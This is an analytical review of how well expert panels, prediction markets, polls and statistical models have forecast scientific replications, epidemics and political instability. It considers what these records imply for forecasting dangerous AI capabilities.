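The other team, repliCATS, ran an expert panel that worked in groups. Each member of a group read the claim and privately gave a lowest plausible probability, a highest one and a best estimate, with reasons. The members then saw one another's answers, discussed them and privately gave second estimates. They did not have to agree, because a formula combined the second estimates into a single forecast. The team's dataset, *repliCATS-SCORE*, covers 4,000 claims and includes the results of 38 such formulas.

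*Large-scale human predictions of the replicability of published social and behavioural science papers* (Mody and colleagues, 2026) compared the two teams' forecasts for 3,000 papers, but could score them on only 37 replications. It measured discrimination by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen claim that replicated had received a higher forecast than a randomly chosen claim that failed. Both teams had a median AUC of 0.76, where guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Median accuracy, the share of forecasts on the right side of 50%, was 73% for Replication Markets and 68% for repliCATS.

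That gap is about two papers out of 37, and the sampling error on either figure is around 14 points in each direction. If the market really were five points more accurate and the two methods disagreed on a fifth of claims, showing the difference reliably would take about 600 replications, nearly four times as many papers as SCORE repeated. The Center for Open Science's announcement gives higher success rates, 76% and 78%, but these come from each method's best-performing metric, which a user could not have identified before the results came in.

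### A panel and a market on COVID-19 research

*Predicting the replicability of social and behavioural science claims in COVID-19 preprints* (Marcoci et al., 2025) compared a panel and a market in harder conditions. In the spring of 2020, governments were using pandemic research that had not yet been peer reviewed. The researchers took 100 claims about human behaviour from such papers and obtained 29 replications with large enough samples. One team used the repliCATS method with 98 people with research experience and 88 undergraduates, and another ran a market and surveys on the same claims.

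| Method | Right side of 50% | Correlation with outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Always forecasting success | 66% | none |
| Discussion groups, experienced | 64% | 0.25 |
| Discussion groups, undergraduates | 66% | 0.18 |
| Market, final price | 69% | 0.41 |
| Survey, average of all forecasters | 72% | 0.49 |
| Survey, five top-ranked forecasters | 76% | 0.41 |
| Formula using the original p-value | 76% | 0.47 |

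Nineteen of the 29 claims replicated, so someone who predicted that every claim would replicate would have been as accurate as the discussion groups. The best methods got only three more claims right. The correlations give somewhat better grounds for preferring the market and the surveys, because the discussion groups' correlations were too small to distinguish from zero with 29 cases.

The p-value formula also set the market's opening prices, so trading began at 76% accuracy and ended at 69%, a net loss of two correct predictions. A difference that small could easily be chance, but there is no sign here that the traders' judgment improved on the p-values reported in the papers. After discussion, accuracy fell from 69% to 64% in the experienced groups and rose from 59% to 66% in the undergraduate groups.

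Research experience made no clear difference to accuracy. Marcoci and colleagues point out that the experienced group knew about research methods in general but had no special knowledge of the topics, which included humour in Italy during lockdown. Probably no one was an expert on all of them. A panel on a new kind of AI capability could have the same problem.

The organisers picked the five top-ranked forecasters with a surrogate scoring rule, which estimates each person's accuracy from other people's forecasts and so needs no outcomes. Such a rule would be very useful where few outcomes are known, although here the forecasters it picked beat the plain survey average by a single claim.

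### Correcting for optimism

Chandrashekar, Viganola and colleagues (2026), in *Using prediction markets and forecasting surveys to predict 28 replication outcomes*, tested forecasters on better-known findings, 28 classics from social psychology and decision-making research. Participants filled in a survey and then each received $50 to trade with in the market. Sixteen of the findings (57%) replicated, compared with average predictions of 70% from the market and 65% from the survey. The correlation with outcomes was 0.43 for market prices and 0.26 for survey forecasts, but both estimates are very uncertain and the difference could be chance.

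Chandrashekar and colleagues cite an analysis showing that earlier replication markets had also overestimated the success rate, by 14 percentage points on average. Subtracting 14 points from the new market's average would have given a prediction of 56%, almost exactly the actual rate.

The same correction, subtracting 14 points, would have made the average forecast for the COVID-19 claims less accurate. The market's average forecast was 62% and 66% of the claims replicated, so the correction would have increased the error from 4 points to 18. A known bias is worth correcting only if the new questions resemble the old ones, which is hard to judge in advance when the subject is changing quickly.

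### Software that learned from experts, then from outcomes

Before SCORE, automated forecasts looked promising. *Predicting the replicability of social science lab experiments* (Altmejd et al., 2019) trained a model on the results of past replication projects. The model correctly classified 71% of a later set of studies, with an AUC of 0.73, about as good as the human teams in SCORE.

SCORE's three software systems did much worse: Synthetic Markets, from Pennsylvania State University, which used trading bots; MACROSCORE, from the University of Southern California; and A+, from the company TwoSix Technologies. In *Innovations in machine assessment of replicability*, Rajtmajer, Balaji and colleagues (2026) explain that the teams had many expert judgments but few replication outcomes, and designed the systems to predict the experts' judgments. The systems matched the overall spread of those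 judgments modestly well but failed to separate claims that replicated from those that did not.

A model trained to imitate experts will tend to pick up their mistakes and add its own, so the choice of training target may explain part of the failure, but not all of it. *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability* (Chakravorti, Fraleigh and colleagues, 2026) studied mixed markets of people and AI agents, using agents trained on 402 actual outcomes. A market of these agents alone still favoured success for all 30 test claims, of which 17 replicated.

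The Center for Open Science then invited outside teams to compete in its Predicting Replicability Challenge. Teams received the text of each claim, details of the paper and, where available, the effect size and p-value. They could also train on hundreds of outcomes from earlier replication projects. In the first round, every team did worse than a constant forecast of 50%, which has a Brier score of 0.25 (Center for Open Science, *Predicting Replicability Challenge*, 2025).

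| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims scored | 132 | 130 | 41 |
| Share that replicated | 52% | 55% | 46% |
| Teams with a Brier score better than 0.25 | 0 of 10 | 15 of 15 | 8 of 15 |
| Gap in replication rate between the top and bottom fifths of forecasts | 4 points | 45 points | 32 points |

The organisers released the first round's outcomes as training data before the second round. Median AUC then rose from 0.53 to 0.66 and median accuracy from 51% to 63%, according to a preprint on the first two rounds, also titled *Predicting Replicability Challenge*. The median model still performed noticeably worse than SCORE's human teams had on their own, smaller set of claims. The best models matched or beat earlier attempts to predict whether the same claims would replicate, depending on the comparison.

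Teams in the first round already had plenty of outcomes, so the kind of outcome seems to matter more than the number. The newly released outcomes came from SCORE, as did the claims in the second round. This explanation is plausible, but the challenge was not an experiment. Seven of the 15 teams were new, and the other eight had had time to improve their methods.

The third round used claims from a different project, on health behaviour. The models could still rank claims fairly well, but their probabilities were less reliable, especially in the most confident forecasts. The Center for Open Science suggests that teams may have expected a replication rate like those of the earlier rounds, which was about ten points too high. An error of ten points on every forecast adds 0.01 to an otherwise calibrated Brier score. The Center wants models to score below 0.20 consistently before it would consider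 them a practical solution, and 0.01 is a fifth of the distance from the 0.25 baseline to that level. Some of the decline may also be chance, since the round had only 41 claims.

### A formula that needs no past replications

Vu and Faridani (2026), in *How Replicable Are Statistically Significant Findings?*, got good forecasts without training on any replications. They use the results of all the original studies in a field to infer how large the true effects tend to be, allowing for journals' preference for significant results. For each study, they combine that inference with the study's p-value to estimate the likely true effect. They then use this estimate and the size of the planned replication to calculate the chance of another significant result in the same direction.

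Scientific findings often have a low chance of replicating. In experimental economics, a finding with a p-value of 0.05 has about a 25% chance of replicating in a sample of the original size, and one with a p-value of 0.01 has a 40% chance. Studies that only just reach significance have often had a lucky sample, which makes their effects look larger than they are.

On 70 studies that also had prediction markets, the formula and the markets effectively tied, with Brier scores of 0.216 and 0.220. The formula did better in economics (0.188 against 0.226), the markets did better on social science experiments from *Science* and *Nature* (0.190 against 0.217), and the scores were equal in psychology. The comparison slightly favours the formula, because the traders made their forecasts before the repeat studies, whereas Vu and Faridani developed the formula years after the results were public, although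 they did not fit it to those results.

Surprisingly, though, a formula with so little information could match a crowd of researchers who could read the papers. It works because statisticians understand very well how a p-value and a sample size relate to the result of a repeat study, but nobody has a comparable theory of how an AI system's test scores relate to the harm it could help someone do.

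### What carries over to AI

SCORE collected forecasts on thousands of claims fairly easily, but finding out which claims replicated was expensive, and the main results came out seven years after the programme began. A government that wants to know whose forecasts of dangerous capabilities to trust would likewise have to pay for many tests, such as trials of how much an AI system helps novices with a harmful task. Companies may also replace an AI model before a trial of it is finished, whereas a published claim stays the same while people test it.

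Forecasts can help decide which tests to run. Holzmeister, Johannesson and colleagues tried this in *Examining the replicability of online experiments selected by a decision market*, where trading helped determine which studies researchers would repeat. But accuracy on the selected cases may not hold for the rest. If organisers test only claims with very high or very low prices, for example, the market will probably look more accurate than it is, because they never test the doubtful cases. Setting aside part of the budget for randomly chosen cases would fix this.

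The best method depended on which past replication results were available. With few relevant outcomes, SCORE's human teams did far better than its software. Models narrowed the gap once they had outcomes from the same programme, but part of that improvement disappeared in a new field. For a new dangerous capability there may be no past outcomes, which favours people at first, though the COVID-19 results are a reason not to expect much accuracy from them. Models could become more useful as test results accumulate, if each generation of AI systems resembles the last. Ranking held up better than calibration in the challenge's third round, so using such a model to choose which systems to test first would be safer than comparing its probabilities with a warning threshold.

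These trials also provide little evidence about how well forecasters estimate low probabilities. About half of the claims replicated, and the usual accuracy measure depends only on whether a forecast is above or below 50%, so a forecaster could score well without being able to tell a 1% risk from a 5% risk.

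## Forecasting epidemics

Health agencies publish new counts of cases, hospital admissions and deaths every week, so thousands of epidemic forecasts resolve in a single season. By comparison, the SCORE study could score its human teams on only 37 replications. Epidemics also change direction, sometimes within days, and forecasts are most useful just before they do, when hospitals can still add beds or postpone operations. There is now a long record of how well models, at least, forecast these changes.

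### The flu and COVID-19 hubs

The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) has run a flu forecasting challenge, FluSight, since the 2013–14 season. In recent seasons, teams from universities and companies have forecast weekly hospital admissions with confirmed flu, nationally and for each state, up to four weeks ahead. Each forecast consists of 23 quantiles. The 95% quantile, for instance, is the number of admissions that the team thinks the real count has a 5% chance of exceeding. The CDC combines the forecasts by taking the median of the teams' figures for each quantile.

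In April 2020 the CDC and a laboratory at the University of Massachusetts Amherst launched a similar COVID-19 Forecast Hub. Two years later it held more than 92 million predictions from 110 models, according to *The United States COVID-19 Forecast Hub dataset*.

Both projects use the weighted interval score, which penalises a forecast for wide ranges and for missing the outcome. For a 90% range, the penalty is the width of the range plus 20 times the distance by which the outcome fell outside it. If a team gives a range of 900 to 1,100 admissions and 1,150 patients arrive, the penalty is 200 + 20 × 50, or 1,200. A team that gave a wider range of 700 to 1,300 would get 600. If 1,050 patients had arrived, the first team would have scored 200 and the second still 600. The full score is a weighted average of such penalties over many ranges, plus the error of the middle forecast, and lower is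 better.

The naive baseline assumes that the coming weeks will look like the last one, with a spread taken from past week-to-week changes. The table compares it with the combined forecasts. The figures in the first row come from *Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality* (Cramer, Ray and colleagues, 2022), those in the next two from *Evaluation of FluSight influenza forecasting in the 2021–22 and 2022–23 seasons* (Mathis, Webber and colleagues, 2024), and those in the last two from *Retrospective evaluation of trained and untrained probabilistic ensemble forecasts* (Frutos, Hines and colleagues, 2026).

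| Target in US states | Period | Error against the baseline | Outcomes inside the 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 deaths | April 2020 to October 2021 | 39% lower | 90% |
| Flu admissions | February to June 2022 | 18% lower | 83–89% |
| Flu admissions | October 2022 to May 2023 | 23% lower | 78–86% |
| Flu admissions | 2023–24 season | 26% lower | 92% |
| Flu admissions | 2024–25 season | 40% lower | 91% |

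The last two rows leave out roughly the first six weeks of forecasts in each season, so they may flatter the forecasters a little.

Single models were much less dependable than combined forecasts. In the first of these flu seasons, only six of 23 entries beat the baseline, and one of the six was the combined forecast. The combined COVID-19 forecast was rarely the best on a given question, but it was the only entry to rank in the top half more than three-quarters of the time. Accuracy also fell quickly for dates further ahead. Cramer and colleagues found that error was about 76% higher four weeks ahead than one week ahead, and the two teams that forecast 20 weeks ahead for every state had roughly three to four times as much error at that range as at one week.

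### When the trend bends

Forecasts were much less accurate in some weeks than the seasonal averages suggest. In the waves that Cramer and colleagues examined, models forecast too few deaths while deaths were rising and too many while they were falling. Flu forecasts did worse in the autumn of 2022, when US admissions climbed from about 1,000 a week around the start of October to 26,600 in early December. Mathis and colleagues report that the combined 95% ranges contained only 29% of the actual counts in the worst week for one-week forecasts, and 15% in the worst week for four-week forecasts. Teams had little past data on this measure, which may explain part of the failure, but the COVID-19 forecasts were also inaccurate while deaths were rising.

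*Comparing human and model-based forecasts of COVID-19 in Germany and Poland* (Bosse, Abbott and colleagues, 2022) included a simple model that estimates the reproduction number, the average number of people each infected person goes on to infect. The model predicts new infections by multiplying that number by a weighted sum of recent infections, and it keeps the number constant into the future. Recent growth therefore continues in the forecast until new data lower the estimate.

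Suppose there are 100,000 cases a week and the number has been growing by 40% a week. A model that extends this trend forecasts 196,000 weekly cases in two weeks. If a lockdown turns the growth into a 20% weekly decline, the real figure is 64,000 and the forecast is about three times too high. At the start of a wave, the forecast is too low. If weekly cases have been steady at 10,000, the model forecasts 10,000, even if a new variant then raises the count to 19,600. In both examples, the data needed to correct the model arrive only after the trend has changed. Trend lines fitted to AI test scores have the same weakness.

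Combining models doesn't solve this problem. A median protects against one team's odd mistake, but not against an error that every team makes by extending the same trend. Frutos and colleagues gave more weight to the models that had done best over the previous two, four or six weeks. In every season at least one weighted version beat the plain median, but it was not consistently the same one. For national admissions in 2022–23, the weighted averages had 2.3 to 3.6 times the plain median's error. A few weeks of good forecasts are poor evidence about a model when conditions are changing, and the CDC researchers concluded that the plain median may be the best choice for now.

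Cramer and colleagues warn that scoring forecasts only at turning points rewards models that predict dramatic changes all the time. Anyone choosing a model for its warnings therefore has to count its false alarms in quiet weeks, as well as check whether it predicted the last turn.

### Experts at the start of the pandemic

People can read about a new variant or a planned lockdown before either affects case counts. They can also forecast before there is enough data to fit a model. *An expert judgment model to predict early stages of the COVID-19 pandemic* (McAndrew and Reich, 2022) reports 13 surveys of US specialists in disease modelling. The surveys began in mid-February 2020, before any large-scale US model was public, and about 19 experts answered each week.

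In mid-March, when fewer than 100 Americans had died of COVID-19, the panel gave a 66% chance of more than 100,000 deaths by the end of the year and about a 45% chance of more than 250,000. About 337,000 deaths had been recorded by then. A model the federal government used in late March predicted 81,000. The panel's middle estimates were also too low, but its forecast was an excellent warning, since almost any sensible threshold for preparing would have been far below 66%.

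The same experts were at first poor at forecasting the following week's cases. In the first four surveys, their median forecast was on average 51% below the actual count. Their forecasts improved after the organisers began sending weekly feedback, but growth had also slowed by then. The panel's 90% ranges contained the actual count in all 13 weeks. McAndrew and Reich suspect the ranges were too wide, but the 13-week result is weak evidence either way, because perfectly calibrated ranges would contain all 13 counts about a quarter of the time if the weeks were independent.

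Recchia, Freeman and Spiegelhalter (2021) point out in *How well did experts and laypeople forecast* that the 80% range the panel originally published for 22 March stopped at 24,180 cases. The count was 33,404.

In April 2020, researchers collected individual forecasts from 140 UK experts and 2,086 members of the public. They asked four questions, including how many people in the country would die of COVID-19 by the end of the year. Each person gave a range they thought had a 75% chance of containing the answer.

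| Question | Experts' ranges that held the answer | Laypeople's ranges that held the answer |
|---|---|---|
| UK deaths | 36% | 10% |
| UK infections | 40% | 8% |
| Deaths per 1,000 infections, worldwide | 42% | 10% |
| Deaths per 1,000 infections, UK | 57% | 20% |

Good calibration would have put 75% in every row. The experts' median forecast for deaths was 30,000 and the public's was 20,000, while the official count was 75,346. The most numerate quarter of the public did only slightly better than the rest. Recchia and colleagues recruited their experts through social media and included statisticians and clinicians as well as epidemiologists, so the study tested informed guesses rather than the forecasts of official advisers. The result is still poor, and the errors on deaths and infections were mostly underestimates, which are the more dangerous kind.

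The individual experts were overconfident but the US panel was not, probably in part because McAndrew and Reich combined the forecasts by averaging their probabilities. If one expert's 90% range is 100 to 200 and another's is 300 to 400, this method gives a combined range of nearly 100 to 400, which reflects their disagreement. Averaging the ends of the ranges would instead give 200 to 300, which is no wider than either expert's range and covers values that both thought unlikely.

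Expert panels can also handle government reactions, which complicate every epidemic forecast. A forecaster who expects a lockdown will predict fewer cases, and an official may read the low number as a reason not to lock down. McAndrew and Reich avoided this by asking for a separate forecast under each policy. In early May the panel expected Texas to average 1,358 new cases a day by 13 June if it continued loosening restrictions, and 825 if it did not. Texas reopened its shops, and the forecast that assumed further loosening was off by 23%, while the other was off by 54%. This single case is weak evidence, but a decision-maker needs a forecast for each option.

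### People against models

Once models had data, researchers could compare them directly with human forecasters. Bosse and colleagues collected human forecasts for Germany and Poland every week from October 2020 to March 2021 and compared them with a combined forecast from other teams' models, five on average. *Human judgement forecasting of COVID-19 in the UK* (Bosse, Abbott and colleagues, 2024) made a similar comparison for the UK over 13 weeks in the summer of 2021. These are the human crowds' errors in forecasts made two weeks ahead, relative to those of the combined models.

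| | Cases | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Germany and Poland | 11% lower | 26% higher |
| UK, ordinary scale | 5% higher | 6% higher |
| UK, logarithmic scale | 9% lower | 3% lower |

In Germany, cases peaked in November 2020, and neither the human forecasters nor the models predicted it. Afterwards, the human forecasts adapted fastest and those of the combined models slowest. Bosse and colleagues suggest that the human forecasters may have known about the partial lockdown announced on 2 November and the stricter testing rules that followed. News seems to have helped them recognise the peak sooner.

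The models did better on deaths because deaths follow cases after a fairly regular delay. A model can estimate that delay and apply it exactly, while people seem to judge it poorly. In Poland, the combined models captured the December peak in deaths quite well, but the human crowd did not.

The human forecasters were also badly overconfident about cases. Their 90% ranges contained 55% of outcomes two weeks ahead and 38% four weeks ahead. Bosse and colleagues combined the forecasts by averaging the ends of the ranges, which would have kept the combined ranges narrow.

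The UK result depends on the scale used to score the forecasts. On the ordinary scale, the largest errors come near the peak, when counts are high. In the earlier example, the forecast at the peak was wrong by 132,000 cases and the one at the start of the wave by only 9,600. The logarithmic scale compares ratios, so a forecast of three times the true figure and a forecast of half of it count as errors of similar size. This scale seems the better choice for early warning, because counts are small at the start of a wave, when there is still time to act. But even on this scale, the human advantage on cases disappeared for forecasts four weeks ahead.

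The UK study also tested how people respond to news of a variant. Delta had been spreading since early May, yet both the crowd and the models forecast too few cases in the first weeks and then overshot the July peak.

Neither people's advantage nor the models' is large or secure. A median of six people contributed to each German or Polish forecast, and the only two who took part every week also co-wrote the study. The models' lead on deaths is somewhat better supported, because Bosse and colleagues cite another study, with 22 to 61 forecasters, in which people roughly matched the models on cases and did worse on deaths. It is plausible that people adjust faster than models after an epidemic changes direction, and the German and Polish data fit this, but the UK results don't clearly confirm it. People also don't always beat models when a threat is new. Farrow, Brooks and colleagues (2017),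 in *A human judgment approach to epidemiological forecasting*, found that a crowd of people beat models on two US flu seasons, but a similar crowd did slightly worse than models on chikungunya, which had only recently reached the Americas.

One flu entry based on human judgment had more encouraging results. Mathis and colleagues note that it was the only entry whose 95% ranges contained more than 80% of outcomes through the surge and peak of late 2022. This evidence is preliminary but worth following up. The entry had too few forecasts for the full evaluation, and very wide ranges would produce the same figure.

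### Local outbreaks

A forecast of national case totals doesn't show where an outbreak will spread next. For *Forecasting the spatial spread of an Ebola epidemic in real time*, Munday, Rosello and colleagues (2025) interviewed 15 Ebola specialists during the last months of the 2018–2020 outbreak in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. The experts estimated the probability that each of several districts would have at least 2, 6, 10 or 20 cases the following month. The researchers compared these estimates with forecasts from two models of how the disease spreads between districts.

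Overall, the experts' combined forecasts and the models had similar Brier scores, but the experts tended to overestimate the probability of small clusters and underestimate that of large ones. For January 2020, they gave the district of Beni no chance of reaching 20 cases, and it had 22. A forecast of zero is especially harmful in a warning system because it won't trigger action at any threshold, however low.

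The experts did better than the models on districts outside the standard list, which experts could name if they were worried about them. Only two such districts had at least two cases in any month, Butembo and Katwa in December, and two of the ten experts had named them, each with a 50% probability. This suggests local knowledge, although seven of the ten experts named Oicha, which stayed below two cases. The comparison also counted every unnamed district as a forecast of zero, which usually scored well because there were so few flare-ups.

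### Markets in disease

The best-known market trial is the Iowa influenza market, in which Polgreen, Nelson and Neumann had health workers trade on future flu activity. *Trouble on the horizon*, a review of ways to anticipate biological invasions, cites the trial among studies in which disease markets forecast better than other methods.

Tung, Chou and Lin (2015), in *Using prediction markets of market scoring rule to forecast infectious diseases*, ran a market in Taiwan where medical professionals traded on flu, dengue and enterovirus, with an automated market maker of the kind Hanson designed. The market's forecast was closer to the outcome than the historical average in 701 of 1,085 cases, or 65%. The Taiwanese health agency relied on that average, so the market would have been an improvement. But a historical average is easier to beat than the FluSight baseline because it ignores everything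 that has happened in the current season. In an unusual season, a trader could beat it just by looking at last week's count.

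## Forecasting wars, coups and other rare political events

People who forecast civil wars and coups have only a few new cases a year, worldwide, to learn from, while epidemic forecasters can check their work every week. Some forecasters of political violence also read intercepted messages and other secret information. Forecasting dangerous AI capabilities also involves few cases and secret information, so the record on political violence is probably the closest comparison available.

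### A model with four predictors

The Political Instability Task Force, a group of academics funded by the CIA, built a model to identify countries that would become politically unstable two years later. *A Global Model for Forecasting Political Instability* (Goldstone, Bates and colleagues, 2010) counted 141 episodes of instability between 1955 and 2003 in countries with more than 500,000 people. These were civil wars, genocides, state collapses and sharp moves from democracy to authoritarian rule, including coups against elected governments. An episode began in 1.9% of country-years (one country observed for one year).

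Political instability begins so rarely that researchers borrowed a method from medicine, which compares patients with similar people who stayed healthy. They matched each of 117 onsets of instability with three stable countries from the same region and year, then looked for differences in data from two years earlier. The final model used four predictors: the type of government, infant mortality, armed conflict in at least four neighbouring countries, and state discrimination against a minority. The type of government mattered most. The odds of instability were about 37 times as high in partial democracies with bitter factional politics as in full autocracies, though the plausible range is 14 to 101. Adding inequality, ethnic diversity or oil exports to these four predictors did not improve the model, and neural networks did not do substantially better.

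Goldstone and colleagues then tested the model on the years 1995 to 2004. For each year, they estimated the weights using only earlier data and ranked every eligible country by risk. The results below count a place in the top fifth as an alarm.

| | Instability began | Country stayed stable |
|---|---|---|
| Top fifth by risk | 18 | 233 |
| All other countries | 3 | 992 |

The model flagged 18 of the 21 onsets. Its AUC, the measure of discrimination used for the replication forecasts, was roughly 0.88, judging from where the 21 onsets fell in the ranking. The AUC for SCORE's human teams was 0.76. But only 18 of the model's 251 alarms, or 7%, were correct.

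### Why most alarms are false

Even a good model of a rare event can raise mostly false alarms. Suppose there is one onset per 100 country-years, and a model catches 80% of onsets while raising false alarms in 10% of stable country-years. In 1,000 country-years, it would catch 8 of the 10 onsets and raise 99 false alarms in the 990 stable country-years. Only 8 of its 107 alarms, or about 7%, would be right. For half the alarms to be right, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 10% to about 0.8% while the model still caught 80% of onsets.

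The usual summary figures obscure this. Goldstone and colleagues correctly describe the model as over 80% accurate, but someone who predicted stability everywhere would have been right 98% of the time while missing every onset. They also report that instability followed 87% of the country-years in the riskiest tenth of their matched sample, but they built that sample so that a quarter of it consisted of onsets. At the real rate of about 2%, the same evidence implies that a country-year in that group had roughly a one in four chance of being followed by instability. In the test on all countries, where the riskiest tenth is a less extreme group, the figure was 11%.

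An alarm can be useful even if only 7% of the countries it flags become unstable. The chance of instability was 1.7% for the average country in the test and 0.3% for countries outside the top fifth by predicted risk. A safeguard that costs 5% of the loss it would prevent is worth buying at a 7% risk but not at the 1.7% average. Sending mediators or stockpiling food might be cheap enough to meet that test, but evacuating an embassy probably wouldn't be.

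Some of the false alarms were also just early. Goldstone and colleagues estimate that almost half of the countries entering the riskiest tenth become unstable within five years, which is about what an 11% annual risk implies. Infant mortality and systems of government change slowly, so a country can stay near the top of the list for years. For the same reason, the model loses little accuracy over longer periods, and it still classified about 75% of cases correctly with data from four years before the event instead of two. It predicts where instability will occur much better than when.

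I would put less weight on the 86% catch rate itself, because it comes from only 21 onsets. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 65% to 95%.

The test was not fully blind either, because the researchers had chosen the four predictors using data that ran to 2003. A later reassessment, *The Future is a Moving Target*, found that the model's predictive power varied substantially over time and peaked in 1995–2004, the period of the test. A model of rare events can perform very well for a decade partly by luck, and it takes another decade of results to discover this.

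### Forecasting deaths and mass killing

Newer projects forecast narrower outcomes. Researchers in Uppsala and Oslo run the Violence Early-Warning System (ViEWS), which publishes monthly forecasts of deaths in armed conflict up to three years ahead. It covers whole countries and, in Africa and the Middle East, grid squares about 55 kilometres across. It combines many models that draw on conflict history, politics, economics and geography. Recent fighting is the best predictor of further fighting, so such forecasts are much better at predicting that a war will continue than that one will start in a peaceful place. Epidemic models also forecast poorly when trends change direction.

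The Early Warning Project, run by the US Holocaust Memorial Museum and Dartmouth College, estimates the risk that a new mass killing will begin in each of more than 160 countries. It defines a mass killing as one in which an armed group deliberately kills at least 1,000 civilians within about a year. Its model uses dozens of predictors, including population, past killings and restrictions on political freedom. In tests on past data, about two in three countries that later had a new mass killing were among the 30 it ranked highest. Those 30 are under a fifth of the list, so the ranking narrows the search considerably, but nearly all of them will have no new mass killing in a given year.

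### Polls against markets in the intelligence tournament

Human forecasters can use news that never enters such models. IARPA's forecasting tournament tested how best to combine their judgments on geopolitical questions. In *Distilling the Wisdom of Crowds*, Atanasov, Rescober and colleagues (2017) randomly assigned more than 2,400 people to prediction markets or prediction polls and compared their forecasts of 261 events over two seasons.

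The market beat the simple average of the poll forecasts in both seasons. But polls of people working in teams beat the market once the researchers gave more weight to recent forecasts and to forecasters with good records, and then moved the combined probability further from 50%, since it was too close. The polls' advantage was greatest early in questions that stayed open for a long time, when a warning is most useful.

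Recency matters when averaging forecasts because people forget to update them. Suppose eight forecasters said 30% two months ago, and two who read this morning's news say 70%. The simple average is 38%, while the average of the newest fifth is 70%. Outdated forecasts are less of a problem in a market, because anyone who reads the news can move the price by trading. In the tournament's final season, Atanasov and colleagues used only the most recent 20% of forecasts from ordinary teams.

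In those teams, weights also depended on past accuracy, and the most accurate forecaster got about 16 times the weight of the median one. Markets also give successful forecasters more influence, because winners have more to bet with, but earnings are a noisy measure of skill, and one large bet can decide a forecaster's result for the season. Among ordinary forecasters, the correlation between a person's ranks in successive seasons was 0.38 in the polls and 0.20 in the markets.

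The 2017 result partly reflected the kind of market used. Traders had to find someone to take the other side of each trade, and Atanasov and colleagues suggest that they may have been reluctant to tie up play money in questions that were months from settling. The later study used an automated market maker, and the polls' error was only 6% lower than the market's for ordinary crowds and 10% lower for elite ones, differences that could be due to chance. Pushing the elite market's prices away from 50%, with the same formula the polls used, removed about 70% of the gap between the elite market and the elite polls. As the cost-loss example showed, though, that correction can be dangerous for low-probability events.

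Markets and polls also seem to capture somewhat different information. *Are markets more accurate than polls?* (Dana, Atanasov and colleagues, 2019) compared market prices with traders' stated beliefs. The combined beliefs were at least as accurate as the prices, and using both was significantly more accurate than prices alone. Asking traders for a probability costs almost nothing, so a sponsor that already runs a market should probably do it.

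Prediction markets have sometimes forecast sudden events well. Asterisk's *Are prediction markets good for anything?* recounts that in June 2025 they gave a 58% chance of US strikes on Iran that week, when bombers were already on their way and many Middle East experts dismissed the idea. This is a single case, and people remember it because the strikes happened. Good Judgment's *Testing Polymarket's “Most Accurate” Claim* reports that superforecasters did better than Polymarket on central-bank decisions, with an error score of 0.135 against 0.159. Good Judgment has an interest in that result because it sells superforecasters' predictions. The result is also weak evidence about coups, because central banks announce decisions on a fixed schedule.

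### The claim that amateurs beat analysts with secrets

The evidence does not support the most famous version of the tournament's result, that superforecasters working from public information were about 30% more accurate than intelligence analysts with classified access.

The figure seems to have entered public discussion through a November 2013 *Washington Post* column by David Ignatius, who relied on an unnamed participant in the project. The main data came later, from an unpublished study in which Seth Goldstein, an IARPA programme manager, and colleagues compared the Good Judgment Project's forecasts with a prediction market on the intelligence agencies' classified network. According to Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler, in *Comparing superforecasting and the intelligence community*, the project's best method was 34.7% more accurate on 139 questions. Fewer than a fifth of those questions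 had closed when Ignatius wrote, so his figure may have had another source.

That best method combined forecasts from both superforecasters and ordinary participants. Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler, who both work for Good Judgment, say no data compare individual superforecasters with individual analysts. They admit that imprecise wording on the company's website added to the confusion. A 2017 paper by researchers from the project also described the result as a win for superforecasters, and Penn Today's *Penn Scientists Show Prediction Polls Can Outdo Prediction Markets* repeated the 30% claim.

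The comparison was also uneven, according to *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* (technicalities, Misha_Yagudin and Arb, 2022), a review for the consultancy Arb Research. A weighted, sharpened poll combined the outsiders' forecasts, while a market that apparently had little trading combined the analysts'. Goldstein and colleagues also picked the winning method after seeing the results, though they reported that several others came within 2% of it.

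In the same study, how the outside forecasters compared with the classified market depended on how the researchers combined their forecasts, with no change in what the outsiders could read. Their simple average did notably worse than the classified market, their own prediction market did about as well, and only their weighted poll clearly did better. Consistent with this, AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* quotes a project member who said that the margin over the classified market was about the same as the superforecasters' margin over the project's own public market.

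The analysts also may not have been forecasting in their own fields. One commenter on the Arb review, who had co-written a white paper on the subject, noted that a specialist in the Horn of Africa might have been betting on the price of the rouble. Some analysts may have treated the market as a game or a break from work.

### The classified market against analysts' reports

A fairer test of method compares forecasters who all have clearance. Stastny and Lehner (2018), in *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports*, took 99 questions from 41 intelligence reports and posted them on the classified market. The reports used phrases such as "moderate confidence", so five experienced analysts read them and estimated the probabilities they implied. The average gap between forecast and outcome was 0.302 for the market and 0.416 for the reports.

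About 18 of the 99 events happened. If an estimate above 20% counts as an alarm, the published figures give this comparison:

| | Alarms | Alarms that were right | Events missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classified market | 66 | 17 | 1 |
| Analysts' reports | 80 | 14 | 4 |

The market gave better warning than the reports, with fewer false alarms and fewer misses, but its probabilities were often far too high. Of the 15 events with market probabilities of around 70%, only four happened. Brier scores reconstructed from the published groupings are roughly 0.14 for the market and 0.22 for the reports, while a forecast of 18% on every question, which was the base rate, would have scored 0.15. Nobody knew that rate beforehand, but the comparison suggests that much of the market's lead came from the reports making events sound too likely.

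The market also had newer information, since its questions opened between 13 and 237 days after the reports came out. Stastny and Lehner tested whether this explained the market's lead by asking the readers to adjust their estimates for current events, but the readers' error fell only to 0.394. The lead was also smaller where the delay was longest, so newer information probably explains only part of it.

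The weakest step is converting words into numbers. On 22 of the 83 questions with more than one reader, the readers' estimates differed by at least 50 percentage points. In *Too soon to tell* (2019), the psychologist David Mandel objected that the market's forecasters chose which questions to answer, received feedback and could update their forecasts. He also found that readers who were better forecasters extracted more accurate forecasts from the reports, so the reports' score depended partly on who read them.

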